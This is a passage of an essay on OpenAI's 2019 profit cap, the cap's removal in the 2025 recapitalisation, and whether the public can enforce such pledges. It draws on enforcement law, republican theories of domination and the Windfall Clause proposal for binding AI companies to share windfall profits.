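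In March 2019, OpenAI set up a for-profit company under the nonprofit's control and capped its first investors' returns at 100 times what they put in (OpenAI, 2019). An investor who put in $1 million could receive up to $100 million, and the nonprofit would own any return beyond that. OpenAI said that if it succeeded, it expected to create "orders of magnitude more value" than it would owe its investors and employees. On that forecast, the nonprofit's share would eventually be far larger than everyone else's.

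OpenAI negotiated a cap with each investor separately and expected later investors to get lower multiples. The first round raised just over $100 million, and its investors' returns were capped at 100 times their money, or a little over $10 billion in total. Microsoft invested $1 billion in the same year but not as part of that round (Fortune, 2019), so its cap was not necessarily 100 times its investment.

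OpenAI also left itself room to change the cap. It wrote in the announcement that "we may update our implementation as the world changes", and that its legal and personal commitment was to the mission. It came close to promising to pursue the mission, but it only described the cap and did not promise to keep it. Irpan (2020), in *So Hey, That Open AI LP Thing*, asked how anyone could know that the 100 would not later become 1,000.

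His worry turned out to be reasonable. *Info on OpenAI’s “profit cap”* cites 2023 reports in The Information and The Economist that the cap would rise by 20% a year from 2025, a change OpenAI had not acknowledged. If the increases compounded, a cap of 100 would pass 1,000 within thirteen years. In the long run, such a cap would leave the nonprofit with nothing unless investors' returns grew by more than 20% a year.

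### How the cap ended

In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares. The nonprofit would receive some of the shares and do charitable work in fields such as health care and education, while the new corporation ran the business. OpenAI had estimated in 2019 that building AGI would take about $10 billion. It now said it needed far more, and that investors providing such sums "need conventional equity".

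Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware, whose duties include supervising charities, to protect OpenAI's nonprofit. The letter argued that OpenAI's legal purpose excluded "the private gain of any person", and that removing the nonprofit's control would violate its duty to the public.

In May 2025, after talks with both attorneys general, OpenAI (2025) announced that the nonprofit would stay in control but that the company would still remove the profit cap. Altman told employees that the cap had made sense when it seemed there might be one dominant AGI effort, but not "in a world of many great AGI companies".

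This is an odd reason for removing a limit on profits. If competition keeps profits modest, hardly any investor will reach the cap, so it costs them little. The cap costs them a lot only if profits are enormous, which is when the public was supposed to gain. Altman may have meant that OpenAI was competing for money with rivals that had no cap, which is a better argument.

OpenAI completed the change on 28 October 2025 with a recapitalisation, in which a company's owners exchange their old claims for new ones. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*, received 26% of the shares, worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. The foundation also received a warrant that entitles it to more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after fifteen years.

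Critics of the original plan compared the old and new structures in Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025). The main differences are these:

| | From 2019 | Since 28 October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Investors' returns | Capped, by separate agreements | Unlimited |
| Nonprofit's financial claim | All returns above the caps, plus a stake of reportedly about 2% | 26% of the shares and a warrant |
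| Mission or profit first? | Mission | Mission on safety and security; otherwise a balance |
| Nonprofit's control | Management of the business | Choice of directors and approval of safety decisions |
| Who governs AGI? | The nonprofit | The company, subject to the same approval |

The rule that puts the mission first now applies to decisions about safety but not to financial ones. The directors must ignore shareholders' interests when deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release, but they may consider those interests when setting its price and deciding what to do with the profits.

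### What the nonprofit gave up

Let V be the total value the company produces for its owners, and let C be the most that investors and employees can receive under their caps. Under the old structure, the nonprofit gets V − C, or nothing if V is smaller than C. Under the new one, it gets 0.26V. The two are equal when V − C = 0.26V, or V = C/0.74.

OpenAI has not disclosed the caps in detail, so any figure for C is an assumption. If C is $300 billion, the nonprofit does equally well under both structures when the company is worth about $405 billion.

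| Company's value (V) | Nonprofit under the cap | Nonprofit with 26% |
|---|---|---|
| $200 billion | Nothing | $52 billion |
| $350 billion | $50 billion | $91 billion |
| $405 billion | $105 billion | $105 billion |
| $1,000 billion | $700 billion | $260 billion |
| $4,000 billion | $3,700 billion | $1,040 billion |

The shares are better for the nonprofit if OpenAI does moderately well, and the cap is much better if OpenAI makes a fortune. Nobody knows which will happen, and that favours the cap. Suppose the company is equally likely to end up worth $200 billion or $1,000 billion. The cap would then give the nonprofit either nothing or $700 billion, an average of $350 billion, while the shares would be worth $156 billion on average. Calculating the cap's value from the company's average worth of $600 billion would give only $300 billion, because that calculation leaves out how much the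 nonprofit gains from the best outcomes.

The comparison leaves out the warrant, which matters only if OpenAI's value rises tenfold, from $500 billion to about $5 trillion, ignoring any new shares. That would take growth of about 17% a year for fifteen years. At $1 trillion, the warrant adds nothing. Above the tenfold level it might add a great deal, but OpenAI has described the extra shares only as "significant".

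Not For Private Gain warns that the warrant could also bias the foundation towards speed when caution would serve the public better. The foundation's safety committee can halt the release of a model, but the foundation could lose its extra shares if it does. People exposed to the risk might therefore prefer a foundation with a smaller financial interest in rapid growth.

Under the cap, the nonprofit would also have to wait for its excess until investors had received their returns, which could take decades. It can in principle sell shares much sooner. If it had to wait twenty years for the $700 billion, that money would be worth about $150 billion today at a discount rate of 8% a year, which is less than the $260 billion in shares it could sell now.

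The caps might also have changed. If C started at $300 billion and rose by 20% a year, it would reach about $746 billion after five years. The old structure would then pay the nonprofit more than the new one only if the company were worth more than $1 trillion. The cap might still have existed by then but given the public very little. The foundation's 26% is not fixed either, because the company can dilute it by issuing new shares to others.

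### Who can hold OpenAI to its word

Under Delaware law, the state's attorney general represents the people a Delaware nonprofit is meant to benefit. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) identifies OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity". People outside Delaware therefore have a legal representative of a sort, but only voters in Delaware, a state of about a million people, choose the attorney general.

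Both attorneys general negotiated conditions before agreeing not to object to the recapitalisation. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) records that the nonprofit's directors owe fiduciary duties to its "public beneficiaries". The new corporation must publish the 2018 charter as its principles and report on its progress at least once a year. The nonprofit must give 21 days' notice before consenting to certain changes, such as a new mission or a change of control. A court in San Francisco can settle disputes, and neither side can end the agreement alone.

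These commitments are enforceable, which makes them stronger than the 2019 announcement, but they mostly cover who runs the company and how it handles danger. None of the California terms sets an amount or a date for the foundation's giving. The attorney general could presumably act if the foundation spent its money on luxuries, but proving that it breached its duty by spending slowly would be much harder.

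Some of the protections also depend on the foundation's cooperation. It has powers over the corporation only while it holds a special class of shares, and the foundation's board decides whether to keep those shares. Rewriting the 2018 charter does not require notice. Index.vn reports that OpenAI's newer principles, published in 2026, contain fewer commitments by the company and more suggestions for the industry.

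An attorney general can also decide not to act. California's attorney general declined to join Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's charitable status and in June 2025 refused to reconsider, according to MLex's *Musk won't get do-over on California AG joining suit against OpenAI* (2025). The office may have had good reasons, since Musk owns a competitor. Still, people who rely on a public official to enforce their claim also rely on that official's priorities and budget.

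Musk had given OpenAI about $38 million in its early years. He accused Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, of breaching a charitable trust, a duty to use donated assets for their intended charitable purpose. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported that on 18 May 2026 a nine-person jury took two hours to find that he had sued too late. The jury was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted the verdict. According to Fortune (2026), she said she had been prepared to dismiss the claims on the spot.

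The jurors did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. Musk's lawyer emphasised this to the Daily Journal and said he would appeal. Because other parts of the case were still open, Musk first asked the court for a separate final judgment on the charity claims. In August 2026, Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续* reported that the court had not yet issued one and that Musk had not filed a notice of appeal.

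Time limits on lawsuits make a pledge like OpenAI's hard to enforce, because a company can weaken it in small steps over many years. After the verdict, Musk wrote that the only question was "WHEN they did it!" (The Decoder, 2026). Whatever the merits of his case, a person who sues at the first small change may not have lost anything yet, and waiting until the loss is obvious may be too late. Musk could at least cite his donations. Someone who had given OpenAI nothing and was only exposed to the risk would probably not have reached trial.

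Public benefit corporation law does little to fill this gap. OpenAI's directors, like Anthropic's, must balance profit against the public benefit and the interests of people the company affects, but only shareholders can sue to enforce that balance. Under Delaware law, the shareholders suing must together own at least 2% of the shares or, if the company is listed on a stock exchange, the lesser of 2% and $2 million worth. When OpenAI was unlisted and valued at $500 billion, a 2% stake was worth $10 billion.

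The statute also provides that directors owe no duty to anyone merely for having an interest in the public benefit. If the company were listed on a stock market, the nurse in Manila could buy shares and sue with other shareholders, provided they together owned $2 million worth. But they would be suing as shareholders, and could demand only that the directors balance interests properly, not that the company pay her.

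The foundation is in a much stronger position because it can replace the corporation's directors as well as sue as a shareholder. But when the recapitalisation closed, every foundation director except Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, also sat on the corporation's board, so they would have had to hold themselves to account. The California agreement gave the foundation a year to have a second director who was not on the corporation's board. It also requires directors who serve on both boards to take annual training on their two sets of duties, which may help honest directors recognise a conflict but does not remove it.

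### What the foundation has paid out

When the cap ended, OpenAI's board chair announced in *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025) that the foundation would initially commit $25 billion to curing diseases and to "AI resilience", meaning technical work to reduce the dangers of AI and protect society from them. He did not say when the foundation would spend the money.

The foundation planned to spend $1 billion in 2026. At that rate, spending the $25 billion would take 25 years. In 2025 it made about $41 million in grants, or about one dollar for every $4,000 of its interests in the company, which were worth about $167 billion. OpenAI's nonprofit reported about $7.6 million in grants on its tax form for 2024, under a single heading for its charitable work.

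The comparison with 2025 is a little unfair because the foundation received its shares only in late October. It could not easily have sold many of them in two months, and selling too many could weaken its influence over the company. A new organisation that tried to give away billions at once would probably waste some of the money. The 2026 plan is a better test, but $1 billion is only about 0.6% of $167 billion.

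American private foundations must generally pay out 5% a year, which would come to more than $8 billion on that wealth. The rule does not apply to OpenAI's nonprofit, because its founders set it up as a public charity. The attorneys general could have asked for a similar minimum in 2025, but California's agreement does not require one.

The Chronicle of Philanthropy (2026) reported that leaders of other nonprofits were concerned about the foundation's close ties to the company. The foundation's spending could serve the business as well as the public. Not For Private Gain gives the example of a programme that teaches people at risk of unemployment to use ChatGPT, which might help them but would also create customers for the company.

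### A pledge abandoned or a claim exchanged?

Critics argue that OpenAI abandoned its pledge when the pledge became valuable. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, argues that the nonprofit had previously held most of the profit interests in a company worth well over $500 billion. According to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*, he thought a fair exchange would have left the nonprofit with more than half the shares. Latsonas (2026), in *The Punctilio of Humanity*, introduces the reversal with an analogy to a devoted vegan who orders a steak one evening and explains that saving humanity may not require being vegan.

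OpenAI's own documents support much of this criticism. In 2019 the company said publicly that it expected returns above the caps to be vast and that they would belong to the nonprofit. It removed the caps before it had paid any of those returns. The timing fits the earlier argument that a company has more reason to break a pledge as the payment grows.

But OpenAI had said that it might change the arrangement, and the nonprofit received shares in return for its old claim, so the documents do not show that OpenAI simply kept money it had promised to give away. Its stated goal in 2019 was for most of the value it created, "monetary or otherwise", to benefit everyone, and OpenAI can fairly argue that free access to ChatGPT counts towards that goal. Still, free access does not replace the money above the caps, which OpenAI had described separately.

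OpenAI argues in its defence that the nonprofit exchanged an uncertain claim for a definite stake, and that this let the company raise the money it needed. In OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), its lawyers wrote that many potential investors had declined to invest because of the old structure, and that those who did invest had made their money conditional on changing it. If so, keeping the cap might have left the nonprofit with the excess profits of a much smaller company, or with none at all.

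Using the earlier figures, if OpenAI would have been worth $1,000 billion with the cap, the nonprofit would have received $700 billion. For its 26% of the shares to be worth as much, the new capital would have to raise the company's value to about $2,690 billion, or 2.7 times its value with the cap. If OpenAI would have been worth only $350 billion with the cap, the nonprofit is better off with the shares even if removing the cap added nothing to the company's value.

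OpenAI might have fallen far behind without the change, since rivals were spending tens of billions of dollars a year. But the lawyers were arguing for their client, and in their letter they did not name the investors or say how much money those investors withheld. The need for ordinary shares also explains why the cap had to go, but not why the nonprofit should get 26% of those shares rather than 40% or 60%.

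The negotiations suggest that the nonprofit could get more than it was first offered. Press reports in January 2025 put its proposed stake at about $30 billion, which Not For Private Gain estimates was between 9% and 19% of the company. Later that year OpenAI said the stake would exceed $100 billion, and the final figure was $130 billion. Part of the increase came from the company's rising value, but the nonprofit's percentage also rose. Two attorneys general were reviewing the deal at the time, though the public documents do not show whether they bargained over the percentage.

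The price received some independent scrutiny. Delaware's attorney general hired her own financial adviser, Moelis & Company, while California's agreement relies partly on OpenAI's assurance that the terms were fair or reasonable for the nonprofit. The reviewers could see figures that the public could not, so their decision not to object is some evidence that the exchange was defensible, though not that the nonprofit got the best price it could. Outsiders cannot check the calculation without knowing the caps and the terms of the warrant.

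The exchange has one clear advantage for people exposed to the risk. It gives the foundation something to spend before AGI arrives, and money spent now on AI resilience might make a disaster less likely. Under the cap, the nonprofit might have received nothing until long after the most dangerous systems were in use. So far, though, the foundation has spent only a tiny part of what it received in the exchange.

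The disadvantage is greatest in the hugely profitable outcomes that developers rely on most when they defend the risk. The cap would have sent most of that profit to a nonprofit that exists for everyone. If OpenAI were worth $4 trillion, again assuming claims of $300 billion, the nonprofit would have received more than 90% of that value under the cap, but would now receive about a quarter.

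## Benefits that depend on the goodwill of the powerful

OpenAI could abolish its profit cap because the company still had partial control over it. Suppose another developer pledges money and everyone knows for certain that it will pay. Doubt then doesn't reduce the pledge's value, but some philosophers think something is still wrong if the developer remains free to keep the money.

Two hypothetical towns sit beside equally dangerous plants. In the first, a trust that the residents control runs a clinic and pays for it by selling electricity from a wind farm. In years with little wind, the money runs out and the clinic closes for a month. In the second town, the plant's owner runs the clinic. He has never closed it and never will, but he could close it tomorrow without giving a reason. The first clinic is unreliable, while the second is *discretionary*, which means that it stays open only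 because somebody wants it to. The second town gets more medical care, but its residents have to stay on good terms with the plant's owner, a complaint that the first town's residents don't have.

### The kindly master

This complaint comes from republican political thought, a tradition that runs from ancient Rome through the English and American revolutions and is unrelated to the modern US Republican Party. Its best-known recent defenders are the historian Quentin Skinner and the philosopher Philip Pettit. Skinner traced the idea to Roman law, which divided people into free citizens and slaves and still counted someone as a slave if their master was gentle.

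The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* describes a well-meaning master who mostly leaves his slaves alone. Republicans deny that this makes the slaves free, because the law still lets their master treat them however he likes. They find it absurd to define freedom as only the absence of interference, since these slaves would then count as quite free, and freer than a cruel master's slaves. By that definition, a slave who learned to read his master's moods and please him would also become freer every year, though only his treatment had improved.

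Republican theorists define freedom as the absence of *domination*, which is subjection to another's power to interfere at will, even if he never uses it. Pettit (2024), in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, explains this definition with an image from Isaiah Berlin, who thought people are free when the doors in front of them are open. Pettit adds that there must be no doorkeeper who could shut one whenever he chose.

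Republicans used to call such power "arbitrary", but Pettit now prefers "uncontrolled", because even a perfectly predictable person can be a master. In one example, Andrea gives Bob the key to her alcohol cupboard and tells him to return it only at 24 hours' notice, however much she pleads. When Bob refuses to return it sooner, he interferes with her but does not dominate her, because he is following her instructions.

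Pettit's rough guide to whether people are free is the "eyeball test". People pass if they can look others in the eye without having reason to fear or defer to those others' power to interfere. If a doctor at the second town's clinic notices a leaking valve at the plant, she may word her letter to the owner carefully, even though she knows he is good-natured. A charity that hopes for a grant from an AI developer has a similar reason to be careful when it criticises the developer's models. Such deference could make the risk worse, since outside criticism is one of the few checks on it.

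*Digital Domination* (Hamilton, 2025) applies republican ideas to AI in advertising and social media, not to pledges of money. In one example, a man shops for an engagement ring in a private browser window so that targeted advertisements won't spoil the surprise. No company has stopped him doing anything, but he has changed his behaviour because of an algorithm. Hamilton argues that users have very little power over these systems or the companies that build them, and that national governments struggle to regulate companies that work across borders and change their products quickly.

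### The cost of leaving

The political theorist Frank Lovett adds that domination depends on how hard it is to leave. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) explains that a worker who could easily find an equally good job has low "exit costs" and depends little on her present boss, probably too little for him to dominate her. Her dependence grows with what she would lose by leaving. Pansardi has suggested that exit costs and power may not be separate, because the boss's power may simply consist in his control of something the worker can't get elsewhere.

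A resident who wants to escape the plant can sell her house, probably at a loss, but nobody can move away from a risk of human extinction. Anyone can refuse the benefit by turning down a cheque, but they would still face the risk.

*Capitalism, Class Conflict, and Domination* argues that capitalists dominate workers even when a basic income would let those workers give up employment altogether. If that is correct, an AI dividend large enough to live on would not by itself end domination. This casts doubt on a reply a developer might make, that AI will make people so rich that they no longer depend on anyone.

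### The argument against relying on goodwill

A republican could object to a developer's pledge as follows:

1. The exposed bear a risk that they cannot leave.
2. Whether they receive compensation depends on the developer's will.
3. Anyone who depends on another's will for something she needs or is owed is under that other's domination.
4. So the pledge gives the exposed a further complaint instead of removing the one they had.

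Premise 1 is true of extinction and roughly true of the plant, at least for residents who can't afford to move. Premise 2 is true of any pledge that the company can withdraw at will. Premise 3 is harder to defend, because Pettit's theory concerns the power to interfere with people's choices, and it is not obvious that withholding a gift does that. If the owner never builds a clinic, the residents have the same options as before.

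Pettit's own remarks about rewards support this doubt. An offer you may refuse adds a new option and leaves your old ones unchanged. *Preserving Republican Freedom* (Lovett and Pettit 2019) also mentions a person with the deciding vote on whether you get a pay rise. You have good reason to defer to him, but Lovett and Pettit say this reason does not come from a power to interfere, so it doesn't show that he dominates you.

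Without a limit of this kind, the theory would imply that every rich woman dominates everyone who would like some of her money, and domination would be too common to be worth complaining about. Philosophers call this the problem of "cheap domination". Gädeke's *Does a Mugger Dominate?* raises a related worry, that the idea of a mere capacity to interfere is either far too broad or turns back into a theory about interference. Whether premise 3 is true therefore seems to depend on what the giver can withhold.

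If the owner puts on fireworks every New Year and can cancel them whenever he likes, the residents might be disappointed one year, but he is hardly their master. The same is true of a company that might send everyone $9.

A livelihood is different because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, people who can't meet their basic needs may submit to exploitative employers or come to depend on "the whims of voluntary charity". In Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Faculty Book*, Pettit says that people without some form of social insurance are "left exposed, to be blown about by others". Tom O'Shea goes further than most republicans by arguing that a person can hold arbitrary power over someone just by being able to refuse help, such as by not driving a patient who can't travel alone. If the owner's clinic is the only one within fifty miles, a diabetic resident is in that patient's position.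 Many more people would be in it if AI took most jobs and they relied on a company's dividend to pay their rent. This is close to the situation that Anthropic's and OpenAI's plans are meant for, since both companies give disruption to people's work as a reason for them.

People can be owed compensation even if they don't need it. Suppose a landlord can return or keep a tenant's deposit as he pleases. If he keeps it, he takes something that belongs to her, even if she is rich and would hardly notice. If the owner likewise owes the residents a clinic in return for the danger, then closing it withholds something they are owed, unlike cancelling the fireworks. He can decide each year whether they get anything for living beside his plant. A wealthy resident with a private doctor has as much reason to complain about this as her neighbours do.

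Pettit also says that a reward you can't refuse, however welcome, reduces your freedom in the same way as a penalty. The residents can refuse the clinic but not the plant, so if the owner presents the two as a package, they can't refuse it.

If a developer's fund is a gift, the developer can withdraw the money without dominating anyone, at least while nobody needs it to live on. But then it is odd to cite the fund as compensation for the risk. If the fund is compensation, the developer shouldn't be free to take it back. The developer could avoid this problem by claiming only that people are likely to end up better off, as on the expected-value view. That claim is consistent with calling the fund a gift, but it doesn't answer people who ask why the developer's directors should have control over their prospects.

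The conclusion still goes too far. The owner could already decide whether to give the residents anything before he mentioned a clinic. His pledge did not create that power, and if he keeps his word, they at least get a clinic. The pledge creates new dependence only when people change their plans because of it, for example if the county closes its own clinic because his is so good. The argument therefore supports a weaker conclusion. A pledge certain to be kept can answer the complaint that people exposed to the risk get nothing for it, but they still receive the benefit only if the developer permits it.

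### Whether only the odds matter

Some philosophers reject this second complaint. Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer argue that talk of domination is an obscure way of describing how likely people are to suffer interference. Kramer imagines a gentle giant who could overpower all his neighbours but has no wish to. On this view, it would be strange to say that they lose their freedom because he has that power.

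This view can explain much of what bothers republicans. A slave who must flatter his master to be left alone can't also speak his mind, so he has fewer combinations of options even if his master never interferes with him. If the clinic doctor's letter might make the town lose its clinic, she is less free in the same way. If there is no chance of that, Carter and Kramer would say she has lost no freedom and should write what she thinks.

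Lovett and Pettit reply that republicans do care about probability but want protection in each situation, however unlikely. Suppose a kindly owner has a 1% chance each year of wanting to close his clinic, and nothing would stop him. A moody owner has a 20% chance of wanting to close his, but a contract would stop him 19 times out of 20. Both clinics have a 1% chance of closing each year. Someone who cares only about the odds should be indifferent, but a republican prefers the moody owner because the contract protects his residents if he wants to close the clinic. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the aim is to make the master "less of a master" rather than to improve him.

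As with the money in escrow, the contract may appeal to people partly because they doubt the odds. But even if both figures are exactly right, the residents with the contract can insist on their clinic, while the others can only hope that the owner keeps wanting to provide it. The two groups therefore stand in different relations to him, though for a sick person this may matter less than the treatment. Republicans can accept this, because they need not claim that freedom is the only thing worth having.

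If a pledge is certain to be kept, it is unclear in what sense the giver can still break it. Pettit holds that good character reduces domination only if it works like a deep neurosis and makes the person unable to interfere. Otherwise the restraint has to come from outside. Niko Kolodny, whose concern is with hierarchy and subordination, thinks it can be enough that powerful people are "resolutely disposed to refrain" from using their power. On his view, a company with a settled and well-known habit of paying might not be treating anyone as an inferior, though Pettit would still say it dominates the people it pays because it could choose to stop.

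### Whether anyone can escape uncontrolled power

Another objection is that the freedom republicans want is impossible. Simpson (2017) argues in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* that a government will dominate its citizens unless they are strong enough to resist it. But a people that strong could also crush any individual, so everyone is dominated either way. Kolodny has made similar points. Applied to a pledge, the objection would be that moving the money from the company to a trustee only transfers the power to the trustee. A court would have to restrain the trustee, a legislature could change the law that the court applies, and voters could elect a worse legislature.

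Pettit answers that the people can control a government without dominating one another. They do it by voting, by challenging decisions in court and, in an emergency, by resisting together. Lovett and Pettit argue that this doesn't give the people as a group power over each person, because people who might act together can't necessarily do so. They imagine a woman who jogs through a park each evening. Any two of her neighbours could attack her if they joined forces, but two would-be attackers can't do that unless each knows what the other wants and they have a plan. In a café in the segregated American South, by contrast, the white customers each knew that the rest would help to throw out a black customer, so they dominated him even if they let him finish his coffee.

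The reply works best in a healthy society, and Lovett and Pettit say only that they hope modern democracies are healthy enough. Moen, in *Freedom and its unavoidable trade-off*, thinks republican freedom may be possible, but that its demand for protection is too vague to say for certain.

Simpson's objection is weaker against a pledge than against a whole theory of government. A company's directors are already organized to meet and vote, so they could quickly cancel an unenforceable pledge. Millions of voters who wanted to raid an independent trust would first have to organize, win an election and change the law. Some uncontrolled power may always remain, but the people exposed to it can reasonably prefer the arrangement that leaves less of it.

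### Philanthropy as power

A company that gives away its wealth well can still hold too much power, because it decides what counts as doing good. The political theorist Rob Reich argues in *Just Giving* (2018) that large-scale philanthropy is an exercise of private power over public matters. Voters can't remove a billionaire whose priorities they dislike, as they can a health minister. In the United States they also subsidise his choices, because his donations reduce his taxes. Reich would still keep foundations, which he thinks can be valuable when they pay for long experiments that governments and businesses would not attempt.

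Emma Saunders-Hastings is more concerned with the relationship between giver and recipient. In *Private Virtues, Public Vices* (2022), she argues that generous gifts can be paternalistic and can put recipients in a subordinate position, even when the results are good. Suppose the owner gives the town an excellent heart clinic because his father died of a heart attack, but the residents mostly have asthma. They are better off than with no clinic, and a council might have wasted half of the same money, but the owner has decided for them what care they need.

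An ordinary donor can fairly answer this complaint by saying that he owed the town nothing, so he could choose his cause, and anyone who wants an asthma clinic can look for another donor. The plant's owner can't say the same if the clinic is supposed to make up for the danger, because someone who owes compensation can't choose its form alone. Similarly, the OpenAI Foundation may be right to put curing diseases and reducing the dangers of AI first. But if its spending is part of the case for imposing a risk on everyone, the people exposed to that risk have a claim to some say in the spending, which they would not have if a stranger were funding medical research.

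### What would remove the complaint

A giver can reduce domination either by giving up power over the recipients or by making them less dependent on him. Republican political theorists disagree about what giving up power requires.

Lovett thinks fixed rules are enough to prevent domination, provided everyone knows them and somebody reliably enforces them. If a court would make the owner pay each resident $500 every January, the residents have no reason to flatter him. But he may have written the rules himself. Lovett once accepted that even apartheid might stop counting as domination if officials followed strict and public rules, though it would still be oppressive. A fixed payment of $5 would likewise end the residents' dependence on the owner's moods but leave them with a bad bargain they had no part in making.

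Fixed rules are also inflexible. A fund that must send out equal cheques can't respond to an epidemic. Republicans can allow some discretion, since they accept that a central bank may set interest rates without dominating anyone as long as it answers for how it pursues publicly known goals. The trustees of a fund could have similar freedom if recipients had a right to contest their decisions. Pettit says this requires governments to give public reasons for their decisions, give everyone an equal chance to object, and have an impartial body hear the objections. A clinic that collects complaints in a suggestion box doesn't meet the last requirement if only its owner reads them.

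On Pettit's more demanding view, the people affected must control the power themselves, directly or indirectly, as Andrea controls Bob. The residents could elect the clinic's board and choose for themselves between heart and lung care. But a majority might then spend everything on the safer side of town and neglect the streets nearest the plant, so the minority would still need rules to protect it and a way to appeal. Control is also hard to arrange for eight billion recipients, most of whom would have no time to follow a fund's accounts. A fund wholly owned by its founding company, such as Anthropic's, gives recipients no control.

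The remaining option is to make people less dependent on the benefit. If the county runs a decent clinic of its own, the owner's clinic becomes an extra, like the fireworks, and people can still get care if he closes it. A public safety net would similarly protect people who might otherwise live on a developer's dividend. They would still be exposed to the risk, however, and the safety net would not settle what the developer owes them for it.

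Making people depend on a legislature instead of a company does not fully solve the problem either. Pettit acknowledges that a state strong enough to protect people from a company is also strong enough to dominate them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that rules that change daily are no better than no rules. If politicians could cut a public dividend for any district that voted against them, recipients would have reason to fear voting against them. Legislatures need courts, elections and public debate to limit their discretion, just as companies need law to limit theirs.

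Even a well-controlled legislature answers only to its own citizens. Republican theorists often use the example of a colony whose imperial rulers mostly leave it alone. Joseph Priestley wrote in 1769 that the English, who could make the American colonists pay one penny, could by the same power take "the last penny they have". The nurse in Manila is in a similar position with the US Congress, which could regulate the companies that endanger her, pay her a share of their profits, or do neither. Pettit thinks peoples should live under an international order that protects them from domination by one another and by multinational bodies. Until such an order covers AI, an American law that paid her a dividend would still leave her dependent on goodwill, because Congress could repeal it without asking anyone in the Philippines.

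## The Windfall Clause and other binding contracts

A developer can limit its own discretion without waiting for a legislature by signing a contract that gives someone outside the company the right to demand the money it has promised. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon et al., 2020), an Oxford report that OpenAI helped to fund, is the best-known proposal of this kind. It proposes that AI companies bind themselves to donate part of any enormous future profits, and that they do so while such profits still look unlikely.

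### How the clause would work

A company would sign the contract with a *distributor*, an organisation that receives the money and spends it or passes it on. It would sign before it had a serious prospect of winning the race to build advanced AI, when the expected cost of the promise is low. O'Keefe and colleagues treat the project as urgent because a company that expects a windfall has much more to lose by signing.

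What the company owed each year would depend on its pre-tax profit as a share of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. If AI made the whole economy far larger, the threshold would rise with it. The rates work like income tax bands, so each one applies only to the profit within its band. The report gives this schedule as an illustration:

| Profit as a share of world output | Share of the profit in this band that the company owes |
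|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | Nothing |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

Suppose a company makes a profit of $5 trillion in 2060, when the world produces $268 trillion (both in 2010 dollars). It owes nothing on its first $268 billion. It owes 1% of the next $2.412 trillion, which is $24.12 billion, and 20% of the remaining $2.32 trillion, which is $464 billion. The total is $488.12 billion, or just under 10% of its profit. Divided equally among ten billion people, that would be about $49 each for the year.

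The small payments in the 1% band let the company get used to paying and the distributor learn to handle the money. A court can also later treat the payments as evidence that the company meant to be bound. In 2020 Saudi Aramco was the only company with profits in that band. O'Keefe and colleagues found no company in history that had reached the 20% band.

The high threshold leaves out much wealth. With world output at roughly its recent level of $110 trillion a year, a company that made $1 trillion in profit would owe only $8.9 billion, or less than 1%. Large American companies already give away about that share of their profits. A developer could therefore expose everyone to the risk and become very rich without owing much. A lower threshold would solve this, but fewer companies would want to sign.

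### Why directors may sign away profits

Directors of an American company must act in its best interests, which may limit their freedom to give away hundreds of billions of dollars. Courts in Delaware, where many large companies are incorporated, mostly defer to directors' business decisions but expect charitable gifts to be reasonable in size. As a guide, they look at the federal limit on tax deductions for such gifts, which the report puts at 10% of a company's taxable income. Payments under the clause could exceed that limit.

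O'Keefe and colleagues answer that a court should judge the directors' decision by the promise's expected cost when they made it. They compare the promise to share options. In 2005 Facebook, which investors had valued at only $100 million earlier that year, granted Mark Zuckerberg options that eventually brought him more than $5.3 billion before tax. No court would have approved a $5.3 billion salary for running such a small company, but the options were worth far less when Facebook issued them.

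The report estimates the clause's cost in the same way, using a hypothetical company in 2019 with a 1% chance of owing $488.12 billion every year from 2060. With a 10% discount rate, its estimate of the expected cost is $649 million, about 60% more than the largest corporate donor gave in 2015. The calculation multiplies by 0.9 for each year of delay, whereas the usual method divides by 1.1 and gives about $1.08 billion. A very large company could afford either sum, and might get goodwill, easier recruitment and less risk of confiscation in return.

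A shareholder who objected would probably have to sue within about three years of the signing, so a challenge brought after the windfall arrived would be too late. English law is even more lenient. According to *England & Wales & Windfalls*, a legal analysis from a wider project that its author shelved in 2023, directors there need only honestly believe that signing will promote the company's success, and courts intervene only if the decision is in bad faith or wildly unreasonable.

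The American argument depends on the windfall being improbable. If the chance were 20% instead of 1%, the expected cost would be about $13 billion by the report's method, and a court might be more sceptical of the promise. It is awkward for a developer to justify the risk to the public by the vast wealth AI will bring, and then tell a judge that it signed the clause because that wealth was so unlikely.

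### When the law enforces a gift

Suppose the plant's owner promises the town a clinic, asks for nothing in return, and then changes his mind. In England and America, the town usually can't sue. The common law enforces bargains, so each side must give something, which lawyers call *consideration*. Courts rarely ask whether the exchange was fair, so the council may have a contract if it pays the owner one pound for his promise or agrees to put his name over the door. A promise to "humanity" in a press release normally lacks consideration, because humanity has given nothing for it.

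American law makes an exception when someone has relied on a promise. The *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, an influential summary of American law, treats a promise as binding if the person making it should have expected people to act on it, they did act on it, and only enforcement can avoid injustice. If a mother promises her son some land, and he gives up his home elsewhere and builds on the land, her promise is binding, though a court may limit the remedy, perhaps to what he lost by moving.

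The *Restatement* makes promises to charities binding even without proof that anyone relied on them. In one of its illustrations, a donor promises a university $100,000 in five instalments and dies after paying two, and his estate owes the other three. California and New York are stricter, requiring the charity to have acted because of the promise. O'Keefe and colleagues think that setting up a distributor would meet this requirement.

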